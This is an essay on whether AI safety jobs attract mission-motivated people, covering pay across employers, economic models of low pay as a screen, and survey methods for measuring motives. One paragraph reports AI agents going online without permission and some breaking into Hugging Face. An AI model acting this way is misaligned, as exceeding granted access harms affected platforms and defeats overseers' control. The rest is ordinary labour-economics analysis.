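# Whether AI safety work attracts people with the right motives, and how to measure it

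## The jobs, the pay and the kinds of motive

AI safety work is research, testing or policy work meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. People do it in AI companies, independent testing organisations, universities and government. Some do it because they worry about the harm, some because they like the problems, some for the salary or status, and many probably for a mixture of these reasons. Economists and psychologists have studied such motives closely among nurses, civil servants, police officers and scientists, but very little among AI safety staff.

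### Who does the work

Safety researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind look for ways to make a model follow human intentions, to understand its inner workings, and to find the inputs that make it misbehave. Most of their colleagues do capabilities work, which aims to make AI systems more capable. The two kinds of work require similar skills, so a safety researcher can often move to capabilities work without retraining.

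Other people check the developers from outside. METR, an independent organisation, tests whether advanced models can carry out long and risky tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models before release for abilities such as breaking into computers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models and can demand documents, investigate developers and impose fines. These jobs, and testing jobs inside the companies, are the evaluation and oversight roles.

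There is no register of people who work on AI safety, and every count depends on what it includes as safety work. The best recent figure for the companies appears in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg columnist's article that Mint published in March 2026. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for the column. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but gave no other numbers. The count may also be too high, since it included temporary fellows and outsiders who report software flaws for a reward.

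The public and independent bodies are smaller. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, and METR has 30 staff. The EU AI Office had 125 in late 2025, but only some of them do safety work, because its six units also promote robotics and socially useful AI. An informal tally of AI safety organisations in 2025 found about 1,100 full-time posts, some 600 of them technical and the rest in policy, governance and advocacy. It missed university researchers who work on safety without calling it that. In June 2026 a commenter on the online post *psa almost nobody is working on alignment* used a narrower definition and estimated that "a few hundred people" work directly on alignment, meaning on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Somewhat over a thousand people is a fair working estimate for the whole field. One employer may therefore hire only a few dozen people a year,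 too few to reveal anything but a large difference in motives.

### What the jobs pay

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the EU's AI Act, compares base pay across these employers, converted to US dollars.

| Employer | Senior technical roles | Policy and legal roles |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 | policy $49,000–$74,000 (starting pay); legal $58,000–$101,000 |
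| METR | $200,000–$340,000 | not given |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, some above $724,000 | about $199,000–$290,000 |

An engineer at the top of the AI Office's pay range who could get a job at the bottom of the companies' range gives up $132,000 a year. At the UK institute, the difference is $66,000. The British government has narrowed the gap for engineers, but it still pays its policy staff far less than the companies do.

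The figures differ in quality. Gardhouse and colleagues took the public salaries from official pay scales and job pages, but they built the ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, in cities such as London, Dublin and Munich, from reports on the salary websites Glassdoor and Levels.fyi. Base pay also leaves out pensions, which can be generous at public employers. The AI Security Institute's August advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), offers up to £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 technical allowance. The institute adds a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary alone, or about £21,600 at that level.

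Equity can be worth far more than base salary. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported from the *Wall Street Journal*, about three and a half times the top of the companies' usual European base range. That average covers roughly 4,000 employees, and a few very large awards can lift it well above what the typical employee gets. No comparable figure exists for safety staff or for European offices. Anyone who holds the shares also has a financial stake in OpenAI's success, because their value depends on the company's future share price.

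Pay is only part of the attraction. Chandar and Frazier, two academics who stayed at their universities, point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that company researchers use models months ahead of any the public can see. A safety researcher might want that access to get better evidence about danger, to enjoy working with the newest systems, or to have an advantage in their next job.

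### Why the checkers' motives matter more than they did

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone online without permission and done things nobody had approved. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the arrangement, and OpenAI promised to match it. An Illinois law requires audits from 2028.

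Each of these measures makes more decisions depend on the people who check, and those people have a good deal of discretion. Under the EU's AI Act, most developers assess their own systems and need no regulator's approval before putting them on the market. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the code of practice for general-purpose models leaves developers to choose the tests they think appropriate and to justify the choice. Somebody inside the company has to decide whether a worrying result deserves another week of testing, and somebody outside has to decide whether to believe the explanation. Even a skilled evaluator has a reason to go easy on a company if they hope to work there, and so does a skilled employee whose savings are in the company's shares.

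### Mission, interest and reward

Mission motivation means wanting the result the job is for, which in this field is less harm from AI. For example, an evaluator might rerun a tedious test late at night because she fears that a dangerous model will otherwise be released. Intrinsic motivation means enjoying the task or finding it interesting, as when a researcher spends a weekend tracing how a model stores a fact because the puzzle fascinates him. Extrinsic motivation means working for pay, career prospects or standing, as when an engineer joins a safety team because the salary is good and the employer's name will help her next job application.

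Employers appeal to all of these motives at once. The AI Security Institute advert offers influence on how governments and companies handle advanced AI, freedom to pursue research "without product pressure", and a salary well above ordinary civil service pay. An application therefore reveals very little about which of these attracted the applicant.

One person can easily have all three motives. Suppose an evaluator tests whether models can break into computer networks. She thinks such models could do serious damage, she has loved this sort of puzzle since school, and she has a mortgage. On a normal day her motives can't be told apart, because the same work satisfies all of them, but a change in the job can separate them. If her employer began to ignore her reports, her mission motive would weaken, though the puzzles would be as good as before. If her work became checking paperwork that really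 did keep dangerous models off the market, she would lose interest in it but still care about the danger. If a capabilities team offered her much better pay and equally good puzzles, the mission would be her only reason to stay. Methods for measuring motives mostly try to create a situation like these, or to find one that has already happened.

People often call a colleague "intrinsically motivated" when they mean that he cares about the cause and would do the work for less money, which is mission motivation. If a questionnaire tries to measure mission motivation by asking whether people enjoy their work, it will give a low score to someone who reads disturbing model outputs all day out of duty, and a high score to someone who would be just as happy making the models more powerful.

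Some reasons for taking a job fit none of the three headings. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) studied about ten million US job adverts from 2018 to 2025 and found that those asking for AI skills were more likely than comparable adverts to mention remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture. A person may choose a lower-paid safety job because it lets her live near her parents, so the lower salary doesn't prove devotion to the cause. A careful comparison has to match jobs on these conditions as well as on pay.

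### Four stages, four comparisons

People hear about AI safety work, apply, are hired, and then stay or leave. Motives can matter at any of these four stages, and each stage needs its own comparison group.

The first stage should compare people who have heard of AI safety jobs with people who have the same skills but have not heard of them. The general public is an unsuitable comparison group because AI engineers differ from it in many ways unrelated to safety. For technical jobs in the United States, a sensible pool is people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems, a definition taken from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. For policy jobs, the pool should be lawyers, officials and analysts.

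At the second stage, a researcher should compare applicants with people who knew of the vacancy but didn't apply. This group is the hardest to find because employers keep no list of them, though readers of a specialist jobs newsletter might serve as a sample. The wording of the advert also matters, because job seekers partly select themselves in response to it. They know little about an employer from outside and treat the advert as a signal of what working there would be like, as Castaneda and colleagues explain from earlier research.

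Hiring involves two decisions. The employer screens applicants, and those who pass can be compared with those who were rejected. Candidates then accept or decline, and those who accept can be compared with people who turned down the same offer. The AI Security Institute asks for a cover note on what draws the applicant to the role, and its screening interview also covers motivation. It also requires a security clearance, for which candidates should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years, and this excludes people for reasons unrelated to their motives.

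For the last stage, the comparison is between people who stay and people who joined at the same time but left, using a measure of motive taken at hiring. Some people resign because they are concerned about harm, so leaving does not by itself indicate weak commitment.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They start from 10,000 engineers, of whom 1,000, or 10%, have strong mission motivation.

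| Stage | People who pass | Strong mission motivation among them | Comparison group | Strong mission motivation in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing of the work | 2,000 | 20% | 8,000 who have not heard | 7.5% |
| Applying | 200 | 40% | 1,800 who knew and did not apply | 18% |
| Hiring | 20 | 40% | 180 applicants who did not join | 40% |
| Staying three years | 10 | 60% | 10 who left | 20% |

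In this example, the share of people with strong mission motivation rises from 10% of engineers at large to 20% of those who hear of the work, 40% of those who apply, and 60% of the ten staff who remain after others leave. The interviews don't change the share, but a manager who surveyed the remaining staff might credit her interviews for the increase.

### Attracting motivated people or making them

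The table assumes that nobody's motives change. But a job can make people who care moderately about harm from AI care more, as well as attract people who already care. New staff see alarming test results, work with committed colleagues, and may persuade themselves that the work must be important because they gave up a large salary to do it. People can also come to care less if their reports are ignored for years.

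An employer cannot tell from a single survey of current staff whether they arrived committed or became committed on the job. If they arrived committed, the employer should look at where it advertises and whom it picks. If they became committed on the job, screening for commitment at the interview will turn away people who would have developed it, and the employer would do better to look at how it treats its staff.

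To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure motives before people start and again later, and do the same for similar applicants who narrowly missed the job. Suppose both groups average 5.0 on a seven-point scale of mission motivation when they apply, and two years later the staff average 5.8 and the unsuccessful applicants 5.5. News about AI or growing older may account for the half point that both groups gained, which leaves 0.3 as the estimated effect of the job. If some of the unsuccessful applicants found safety work elsewhere, that estimate is probably too low. The researcher must also keep surveying people who leave, because when the less committed leave, the average among those who remain rises even if no individual has changed.

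## Which motives count as right, and how pay changes who applies

An employer that wants people with the right motives has to decide which motives count. Some employers would require evaluators to care about harm from AI. Others would accept anyone who does the work honestly, whatever their reasons. Still others would mainly ask whether evaluators have anything to gain from the company they check. These standards require different measurements, and each would admit people the others would reject.

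### Caring, conduct and independence

The case for mission motivation starts with the fact that no contract can list everything a good evaluator should do. Heyes (2003) makes this point in *The Economics of Vocation*, a paper on nurses' pay published in a journal in 2005. A hospital can require a nurse to give a certain number of injections, but it can't require her to give them with "tender loving care". Likewise, an AI company can require an evaluator to run forty tests, but it can't require her to think of a better one after work. Someone who wants less harm from AI is more likely to do such things unasked.

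Wanting a result is different from wanting to bring it about oneself. Heyes explains that a person who cared only about results would be equally happy teaching disabled children or earning money in a bank to pay for the teaching. He thinks people with a vocation want to do the worthy work themselves. An applicant for AI safety work might want either. If she only wants less harm, she should be glad to lose the post to someone she knows is much better. If she isn't glad, she also wants the work, the salary or the credit. A measure of mission motivation should therefore cover both how much she wants the result and what she would give up for it.

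The best reason to judge evaluators by their conduct alone is that a dangerous model is just as dangerous whether the person who discovers this was worried about it or wanted a bonus. Conduct is also harder to fake than a motive, and judging by it opens the job to skilled people who are unsure how dangerous AI is and would rather not pretend in an interview. An employer who took this view would hide known faults in a test model and count how many each evaluator found, have a second team repeat some of the tests, and check whether unwelcome results reached the final report. These checks work well for routine testing, but less well for an ambiguous result that one tired evaluator sees the night before a release.

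Sincere concern can also make an evaluator lenient. If she believes that one company is more careful than its rivals, she may pass its model to keep the rivals from getting ahead. This is why some people would put independence first. It is also the easiest of these qualities to check, because it is largely a matter of facts such as what shares she owns, which companies she has applied to, where she used to work and who funds her organisation. An employer can change some of these facts by rule, for example by making staff sell their shares. But an evaluator with no ties may still be careless, and one who is terrified of AI may see danger in every ambiguous result. However, the economist Canice Prendergast has argued that some public jobs need biased officials.

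For evaluation and oversight roles, conduct matters most, because the public relies on the report and not on the feelings behind it. Mission motivation and independence are valuable in these roles because they make honest work more likely when nobody can check it. For a safety researcher who chooses her own problems, independence matters less, and what she cares about decides what she works on. An employer can inspect conduct and impose independence, but it can't order people to care. It has to attract people who already care, or hope that the people it hires will come to care. Economists have mostly studied how pay affects an employer's ability to attract people who already care.

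### Low pay as a filter

*Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2005) summarises the simplest model, which comes from *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations* (Handy and Katz, 1998). In this model, candidates differ in ability and motivation, and the employer can test for ability but can't tell who is motivated. A motivated candidate gets something from the job besides money, so her reservation wage, the lowest pay she would accept, is below that of an equally able person who isn't motivated. The employer sets its pay between these two wages so that only motivated people apply, then uses the ability test to remove the weaker ones.

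Low pay screens out people with the wrong motives only if the mission is the only thing besides money that attracts applicants. *The Moral High Ground* (2007), an article on pay in Canadian nonprofits, describes a model by Eckel and Steinberg in which managers value perks as well as income and the public good. AI safety jobs have considerable perks, such as early access to new models and a famous employer on a CV, and a low salary does not deter someone who wants those.

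Heyes shows what happens as pay rises. Everyone has an outside option, the best other job they could get, and its value varies from person to person. People without a vocation apply if the wage w is higher than their outside option. People with a vocation apply if w + v is higher, where v is the value they place on doing the work. If π is the share of the population with a vocation and F(x) is the share of people whose outside option is below x, the share of applicants with a vocation is

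p = πF(w + v) / [πF(w + v) + (1 − π)F(w)].

In an invented example, 1,000 potential nurses have outside options spread evenly between £20,000 and £40,000. A fifth of them have a vocation, which makes nursing worth an extra £5,000 a year to them. At a wage of £25,000, 100 people with a vocation apply and 200 without, so the share with a vocation is a third. At £30,000, 150 with a vocation apply and 400 without, so the share falls to 27%. The share falls with every pay rise as long as each extra pound increases the number of applicants by a smaller percentage than the one before, which is true of most distributions that economists use.

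But the number of applicants with a vocation rose from 100 to 150. The higher wage makes things worse only for a hospital that can't identify them, and Heyes accepts that raising pay would become easier if psychometric tests could reveal who has a vocation. He adds that a hospital can also attract these nurses by offering more time with patients and less administration, because in his model their extra satisfaction comes only from time with patients. An institute that wanted evaluators who love testing could likewise offer them more testing and less administration. To attract people who care about the outcome, it would do better to show that somebody acts on its reports.

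Nursing economists disputed this argument. *Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse* (2006) answered Heyes with an economic analysis it presented as more adequate. One objection is that a caring nurse may have a family to support. Another is that the argument, taken to its limit, recommends staffing hospitals with volunteers. Fedele (2015), in *Well-Paid Nurses are Good Nurses*, objects that the low-pay result conflicts with the empirical evidence, and offers a model that separates intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. But Heyes's claim is narrower than his critics sometimes suggest. He argues that a higher wage has a hidden drawback, not that hospitals should never pay a higher wage.

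### Matching people to missions

In the models above, a person either cares or doesn't. In *Competition and incentives with motivated agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) instead assume that people care about particular missions, so a worker who is devoted in one organisation may be indifferent in another.

A simplified version shows why this matters to an employer. Suppose a project is worth $80,000 to the employer if it succeeds, and a worker's effort determines the chance of success. She tries harder the more she gains from success, and the chance equals the sum of her bonus for success and the value she places on it, divided by $100,000. If she doesn't care about the mission, the best bonus for the employer to offer is $40,000. The project succeeds 40% of the time, and the employer expects to keep $16,000 after paying the bonus. If she shares the mission and values success at $20,000, she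 works harder for a smaller bonus. The best bonus falls to $30,000, the chance of success rises to 50%, and the employer expects to keep $25,000.

Two people can be equally worried about AI, yet one thinks companies should stop training more powerful models and the other thinks the most careful company should stay ahead. The first might work hard at an institute that publishes warnings but do the minimum at an AI company. Both would score the same on a questionnaire about concern for AI risk, so an employer should also ask whether applicants agree with its approach.

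### When the employer can see who cares

In Delfgaauw and Dur's model, an employer posts a salary, some suitable people happen to see the advert, and each decides whether applying is worth the trouble. A higher salary makes it more likely that somebody applies, but the extra applicants are less motivated than those who would have applied anyway. This doesn't hurt an employer that can observe motivation, because it hires the most motivated applicant, but an employer that can't has to choose at random, so the expected motivation of the person it hires goes down. The best salary is therefore lower for an employer that can't observe motivation.

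It is still not the lowest possible salary. Handy and Katz assume an unlimited supply of candidates of every type, but in Delfgaauw and Dur's model the most devoted candidate may never see the advert, so a salary that only she would accept could leave the post empty. This could realistically happen in a field as small as AI safety.

Applicants can also try to show that they care. If their signals are credible, all of them will signal, and the employer does as well as if it knew how motivated each one was. Otherwise, everyone claims to be as motivated as possible, and the employer learns nothing from the claims. In an earlier version of the paper, Delfgaauw and Dur found that motivated applicants hide their motivation when a powerful employer sets pay individually, because an employer who knows that someone would work for less may offer less. A fixed pay scale removes this reason to hide motivation,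 but applicants are still tempted to exaggerate it.

### A thousand candidates

In an invented example that combines these effects, an employer has 40 posts and 1,000 possible candidates. Of the candidates, 200 are able and could earn $300,000 a year elsewhere, and 800 are ordinary and could earn $150,000. A fifth of each group cares about the mission and would value working on it at $120,000 a year. An able person who cares would therefore accept any salary above $180,000, and an ordinary person who cares any salary above $30,000. The employer measures ability perfectly, hires the ablest applicants, and chooses at random among equally able ones.

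| Salary | Able applicants | Ordinary applicants | Able people hired | Mission-motivated people hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 40 |
| $160,000 | 0 | 800 | 0 | about 8 |
| $200,000 | 40 | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| $310,000 | 200 | 800 | 40 | about 8 |

At $200,000, the only able people who apply are the 40 who care about the mission, so the employer gets the staff it wants without asking about motives. At $310,000, all 200 able people apply, and a random 40 of them include about 8 who care. The employer then pays $4.4 million a year more and hires about 32 fewer mission-motivated people.

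The employer might still have to pay $310,000. It might need 100 able people and find only 40 at $200,000, or its managers might not know that $200,000 is the right figure, since nobody publishes a list of outside options. At $310,000, a perfect measure of motive would raise the number of mission-motivated people among the 40 hired from 8 to 40. With a rough measure that 70% of those who care pass and 30% of those who don't, 76 of the 200 able applicants would pass, 28 of whom care. The employer could then expect about 15 mission-motivated people among its 40 hires. At $200,000, the same measure would bring no benefit, and the employer would lose some good people if it rejected those who failed.

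A salary is high, in this sense, if it exceeds what the people being hired could earn elsewhere. At $160,000, the employer therefore has the same problem with its ordinary applicants. An employer should compare its salary with what its likely recruits could earn elsewhere, not with the average for the field. If the outside options assumed here were real, pay alone would identify committed applicants at $200,000, the bottom of METR's range for senior technical roles, but not at the top of that range.

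### If ability and concern go together

The example's figures depend heavily on the assumption that able people are no more likely to care than anyone else. If half of the able candidates cared, 20 of the 40 people hired at $310,000 would be mission-motivated without any measurement. If only one in twenty cared, 10 able people would apply at $200,000, so the employer would have to fill the other 30 posts with ordinary candidates. At $310,000, it would hire about 2 people who cared.

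Barigozzi and Raggi work out the general case in *The Lemons Problem in a Labor Market with Intrinsic Motivation* (2013). A pay rise can attract people who are more skilled but less motivated. It can also attract people who are better or worse in both respects, but only if skill and motivation tend to go together. Which of these happens depends on how steeply outside pay rises with skill. If it rises steeply, people who are both skilled and motivated have such good alternatives that they are the last to apply, and a higher salary brings them in. If outside pay hardly depends on skill, they apply first, and a higher salary adds people who are below average in both respects.

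Pay in AI rises very steeply with skill, which makes the favourable result more plausible there than in most vocational work. Barigozzi and Raggi found a positive link between skill and motivation among workers in Italian social cooperatives. In a recruitment drive for Mexican civil servants, higher pay attracted more capable applicants who were no less motivated. Nobody has published the correlation between skill and motivation for AI engineers.

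*Managerial Talent, Motivation, and Self-Selection into Public Management* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2010) gives another reason why the ablest may stay away. It models an economy in which some managers like working in the public sector and accept less money to do so. Their willingness to accept less lowers what the public sector pays for each unit of output, so the most productive managers lose the most by joining. A fixed liking for public service can't make up the difference for them. But if managers' satisfaction depends only on how much they achieve, the ablest also gain the most satisfaction and are no more likely than others to go elsewhere. In the 1,000-candidate example, suppose that able people prevent twice as much harm and therefore value the mission at $240,000. They would accept any salary above $60,000, and the employer could hire all 40 of them at $100,000 each.

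Delfgaauw and Dur conclude from their main model that governments waste money if they raise managers' pay to private-sector levels. That conclusion depends on the assumption that two middling managers can replace one brilliant one, so it is much less convincing for AI evaluation, where ten middling testers may all miss a flaw that one exceptional tester would find.

### Who can afford a low salary

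Low pay also selects people who don't need the money. Suppose that a quarter of the able candidates have family wealth, both among those who care about the mission and among those who don't. The rest took on mortgages and school fees expecting to earn $300,000, and can't manage on less than $250,000. At the earlier salary of $200,000, only 10 of the 40 able people who care can apply. Suppose also that 20 wealthy people who don't care would take the job because it sounds interesting. The employer then gets 30 able applicants who would each give up $100,000 a year, but only 10 of them care about the mission.

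The employer would wrongly conclude that its modest salary had attracted 30 devoted people. Paying $260,000 would work much better, because all 40 able people who care could then afford to apply. Inferring motive from a pay cut requires accounting for savings, debts and dependants, because losing $100,000 is a much greater sacrifice for some people than for others.

### Telling whether a pay rise helped

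Employers can't see most of the quantities in these models, but they can count applications. In *Incentives and Selection*, Castro-Pires and Georgiadis (2026) study contracts that reward output when workers differ in skill. They show that such contracts improve the mix of applicants only if applications rise by a larger percentage in the group the employer wants. That percentage is ΔG/G, where G is the share of a group that applies and ΔG is the rise in that share. Most economists had assumed that these contracts improve a workforce because skilled people gain most from them. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis note that their reasoning also holds when people have motives other than money.

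For example, suppose 40 mission-motivated people and 20 others apply for a job. The employer then raises the salary and gives staff more freedom to publish, changes that are together worth $50,000 a year to mission-motivated people and $20,000 to the others. Ten more people apply from each group. Applications rise by 25% among mission-motivated people and by 50% among the others, so the mission-motivated share falls from 67% to 63%. Mission-motivated people valued the changes more, but most of those the changes could have persuaded had already applied.

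The paper also gives employers a test that doesn't require knowing how accurate their screening is. If the wanted group is more likely to pass the screening, a rise in the overall pass rate after a change in pay means the mix of applicants has improved. With the rough measure of motive described earlier, which passes 70% of applicants who care and 30% of the others, the pass rate in this example would fall from 57% to 55%.

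With 60 to 80 applicants, an employer could not distinguish such a fall from chance. The test also assumes that people of each type pass as often after the pay rise as they did before. This is reasonable for a programming exercise but doubtful for an interview about motives, because a bigger salary gives people who don't care about AI risk a better reason to learn what to say about it. The pass rate could then rise even if a smaller share of applicants cared about AI risk.

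### The argument over generous funding

People in the field have argued about this less formally. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and its donors have funded much AI safety work. In 2022, when money was unusually plentiful, several people warned on the movement's online forum that generous grants and salaries would attract opportunists, who would pretend to have the right concerns to get paid. Others replied that low pay drives away capable people, many of whom have better offers or can't afford to turn them down.

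Both groups could be right about different employers. The warning applies to the move from $200,000 to $310,000 in the example, if the employer cannot tell which applicants care. The reply applies to an employer that pays $160,000 and gets no able applicants. Neither side had figures on applicants' outside options or motives, so they could not establish which situation was more common.

Some contributors worried more about people already in the field than about newcomers, because the companies' higher pay also draws committed researchers to them, and perhaps from there into capabilities work. Others compared salaries at Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic's staff care more about safety, it should be able to pay them less. But it may be choosing from a smaller pool of people who work harder for the mission, and both their scarcity and their harder work would push its salaries up. Similar pay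 at two companies is therefore weak evidence of whether their staff have similar motives.

A related worry is that recruiting too many people too quickly would fill the field with weak or uncommitted researchers. MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers under experienced mentors, answered that it was expanding only as fast as it could find mentors and talented applicants. It agreed that rapid growth was risky, but thought that training many researchers at once made more sense if powerful AI might arrive soon. For its summer 2023 intake it advertised more widely, including on a popular YouTube channel, and expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker. Before applications closed, it reported that this advertising had not brought a great influx. A limited number of mentors stops a surge of applicants from becoming a surge of researchers, but it doesn't keep out able people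 who want the training for a career in capabilities work, because they would pass a test of research skill as easily as anyone else.

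## Asking people about their motives

The simplest way to learn why people want a job is to ask them. A researcher has to choose whom and what to ask, protect people who answer honestly, and compare the scores. Psychologists have already written and tested good questions about work motives. It is harder to find enough people and get frank answers, because AI safety is a small field and most people in it can guess what an employer wants to hear.

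### Choosing whom to ask

A researcher may want to know whether applicants for AI safety jobs care more about harm from AI than equally skilled engineers who apply for other jobs. Ideally, she would survey everyone who applied to several safety employers in one year and everyone who applied for comparable engineering jobs in the same period. Surveying current staff would not show how applicants differ, because the results would also depend on who was hired and who stayed.

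Only employers have lists of applicants, so researchers without their help must build their own lists of people to survey. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) began their CSET survey, *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, with nearly 3,500 people who had written dissertations on AI at top-ranked American universities. They found email addresses for 2,325 and received 254 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 11%. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) took names from AI papers posted online and wrote to 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited.

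A low response rate matters mainly when the people who answer differ from those who don't. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, says she ignored an invitation to one large survey of AI researchers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to be heard.

A survey about motives could badly overstate how common mission motivation is if people who have it are more likely to reply. Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 engineers, 200 of whom have strong mission motivation. If 30% of those 200 reply, but only 10% of the other 800 do, she receives 60 replies from the first group and 80 from the second. She would conclude that 43% of engineers have strong mission motivation, when the true figure is 20%. Comparing safety staff with other engineers removes the error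 only if it is equally large in both groups, and it may not be, because a survey about AI safety probably interests safety staff more.

Weighting can correct part of the problem. In CSET's survey, 54% of respondents worked in universities, but an earlier CSET study of similar graduates had found only 34%. A researcher can give academics' answers less weight and company employees' answers more. This doesn't help if the company employees who reply are more concerned than those who don't. To check for this, the researcher could send a two-minute version of the survey to a random sample of people who ignored the long one, and pay them well to answer.

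### Three questionnaires

A good questionnaire asks about each motive several times in different words, so one misread statement doesn't decide the score. Its designers also have to show that it is reliable (people get similar scores when they answer again) and valid (the scores reflect the motive and not something else, such as general cheerfulness).

The psychologist Teresa Amabile and her colleagues published the Work Preference Inventory in 1994. It has 30 statements, and people rate how true each one is of them on a four-point scale. Half concern intrinsic motivation, for example that curiosity drives much of what a person does or that they enjoy completely new kinds of problems. The other half concern extrinsic motivation, such as a strong interest in the money they can earn or a wish for others to notice their talent. Researchers average the ratings in each half, and can also split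 the intrinsic score into enjoyment and challenge, and the extrinsic score into pay and outside recognition.

Amabile's team tested the inventory on students and working adults and found that the two main scores were largely independent, so a person can be strongly motivated by both puzzles and money. Scores also stayed fairly stable over time. But none of the statements is about what the work is for, so the inventory can't distinguish a safety researcher who fears AI from a capabilities researcher if both enjoy the same puzzles.

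Marylène Gagné and her colleagues published the Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale in 2015. People rate 19 possible reasons for putting effort into their job from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), and the researcher averages the ratings within six groups of reasons. Three reasons concern enjoyment and interest, three concern personal values (for instance, that effort in this job fits what one believes in), four concern pride, guilt and shame, three concern other people's approval, and three concern money and job security. The last three concern seeing no point in the work. Gagné's team tested the scale on more than 3,000 workers in nine countries. Those with high scores for interest and values tended to report greater well-being and commitment to their employer.

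Separate scores for interest and values are useful in AI safety. An evaluator who averages 6.7 on interest and 3.3 on values might happily move to a capabilities team for its puzzles, while a colleague who averages 3.7 on interest and 6.3 on values is more likely to stay when the testing gets dull. A high values score doesn't prove that someone is motivated by the mission, though, because the values could be careful workmanship or loyalty to a team.

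James Perry, a scholar of public administration, published a scale of public service motivation in 1996. Its 24 statements cover attraction to policy making, commitment to the public interest, compassion and self-sacrifice. One is roughly that making a difference to society matters more than personal achievement. Government employees usually score higher than company employees, which is some evidence that the scale works, although their jobs may have raised their scores. An international team later shortened the scale to 16 statements and tested it in 12 countries. People in different countries understood some statements so differently that comparing national averages was unsafe. AI safety employers recruit internationally, so they would have the same difficulty comparing applicants from different countries.

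| Scale | Interest in the task | Pay and standing | Wanting the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work Preference Inventory | 15 statements | 15 statements | none |
| Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale | 3 reasons | 6 reasons | 3 reasons about personal values in general |
| Public service motivation scale | none directly | none directly | most of its 24 statements, but about society, not AI |

A sensible survey would therefore use Gagné's scale and add a few statements about AI. For example, a researcher might ask people whether they would take a duller job if it prevented more harm, or be glad to see a clearly better candidate get their post. She would have to test these additions herself on a few hundred AI engineers. If people who agree with one statement usually agree with the others, and their answers don't simply reflect interest in the work, the new statements probably measure something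 distinct.

### What surveys of the field have asked

In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop) reports that the alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on sensitivity to negative emotion, openness to ideas, conscientiousness and extraversion in a personality test. On a questionnaire about moral values, they scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism, and their views on individual liberty varied widely. The effective altruists scored higher than the alignment researchers on compassion and agreeableness,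 but lower on liberty.

Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what draws people to AI safety. That may be true, but they compared alignment researchers with general population figures from an earlier paper that had tested the personality questionnaire. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and men outnumbered women by about nine to one. Without a comparison group of young, mostly male AI engineers from outside the safety field, nobody can tell whether this trait is specific to people who choose safety work or common among people who choose AI.

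None of the scales AE Studio describes measures why people do their jobs. They cover personality, moral values, risk-taking, self-control, concern for others and patience with money. More than 70% of the alignment researchers were extremely patient when choosing between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and Berg and colleagues take this as further evidence that the researchers are who they claim to be. But people with savings can also afford to wait. More than 60% supported pausing or drastically slowing AI development. That fits mission motivation better, since a pause could shrink the industry that employs them, but they gave up nothing by supporting one in a survey.

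Survey respondents also described the typical alignment researcher in their own words. AE Studio had a language model summarise the answers, and the summary mentions ambition combined with "intrinsic motivation". This is a group's flattering description of its own members, and "intrinsic" here may well mean devotion to the cause.

When AE Studio posted its results, a reader who had abandoned the survey halfway guessed that most respondents were junior people who were less involved in the field and had time to spare. AE Studio replied that they included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, that about 80% had funding for their work, and that about 75% had done it for more than a year. This shows that the sample wasn't made up of hobbyists, but not that it was typical, because AE Studio listed an organisation if a single employee answered. AE Studio also argued that $40 for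 15 minutes, or $160 an hour, was worth even a busy person's time. But the money went to charity, so the offer was worth most to people who care about charities, and a survey of motives should avoid rewarding the trait it is trying to measure.

The 254 graduates in CSET's survey are a more useful comparison group, because Aiken and colleagues asked them how important various factors were in making a job attractive. Between 64% and 70% called each of four factors extremely important: chances to grow, colleagues and culture, interesting technical challenges, and freedom to pursue their own research. About half said the same of salary, and about half said it of positive social impact.

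About half of the AI graduates in CSET's survey called social impact extremely important, which is high for a group not selected for any interest in safety. If a safety institute found that 70% of its staff gave the same answer, they would be only about 20 points above ordinary AI graduates. The comparison is limited because a graduate who ticks "social impact" may be thinking of better medicine. CSET also collected the answers between November 2019 and January 2020, well before the present boom in AI and AI salaries, and used a single question for each factor instead of a tested scale.

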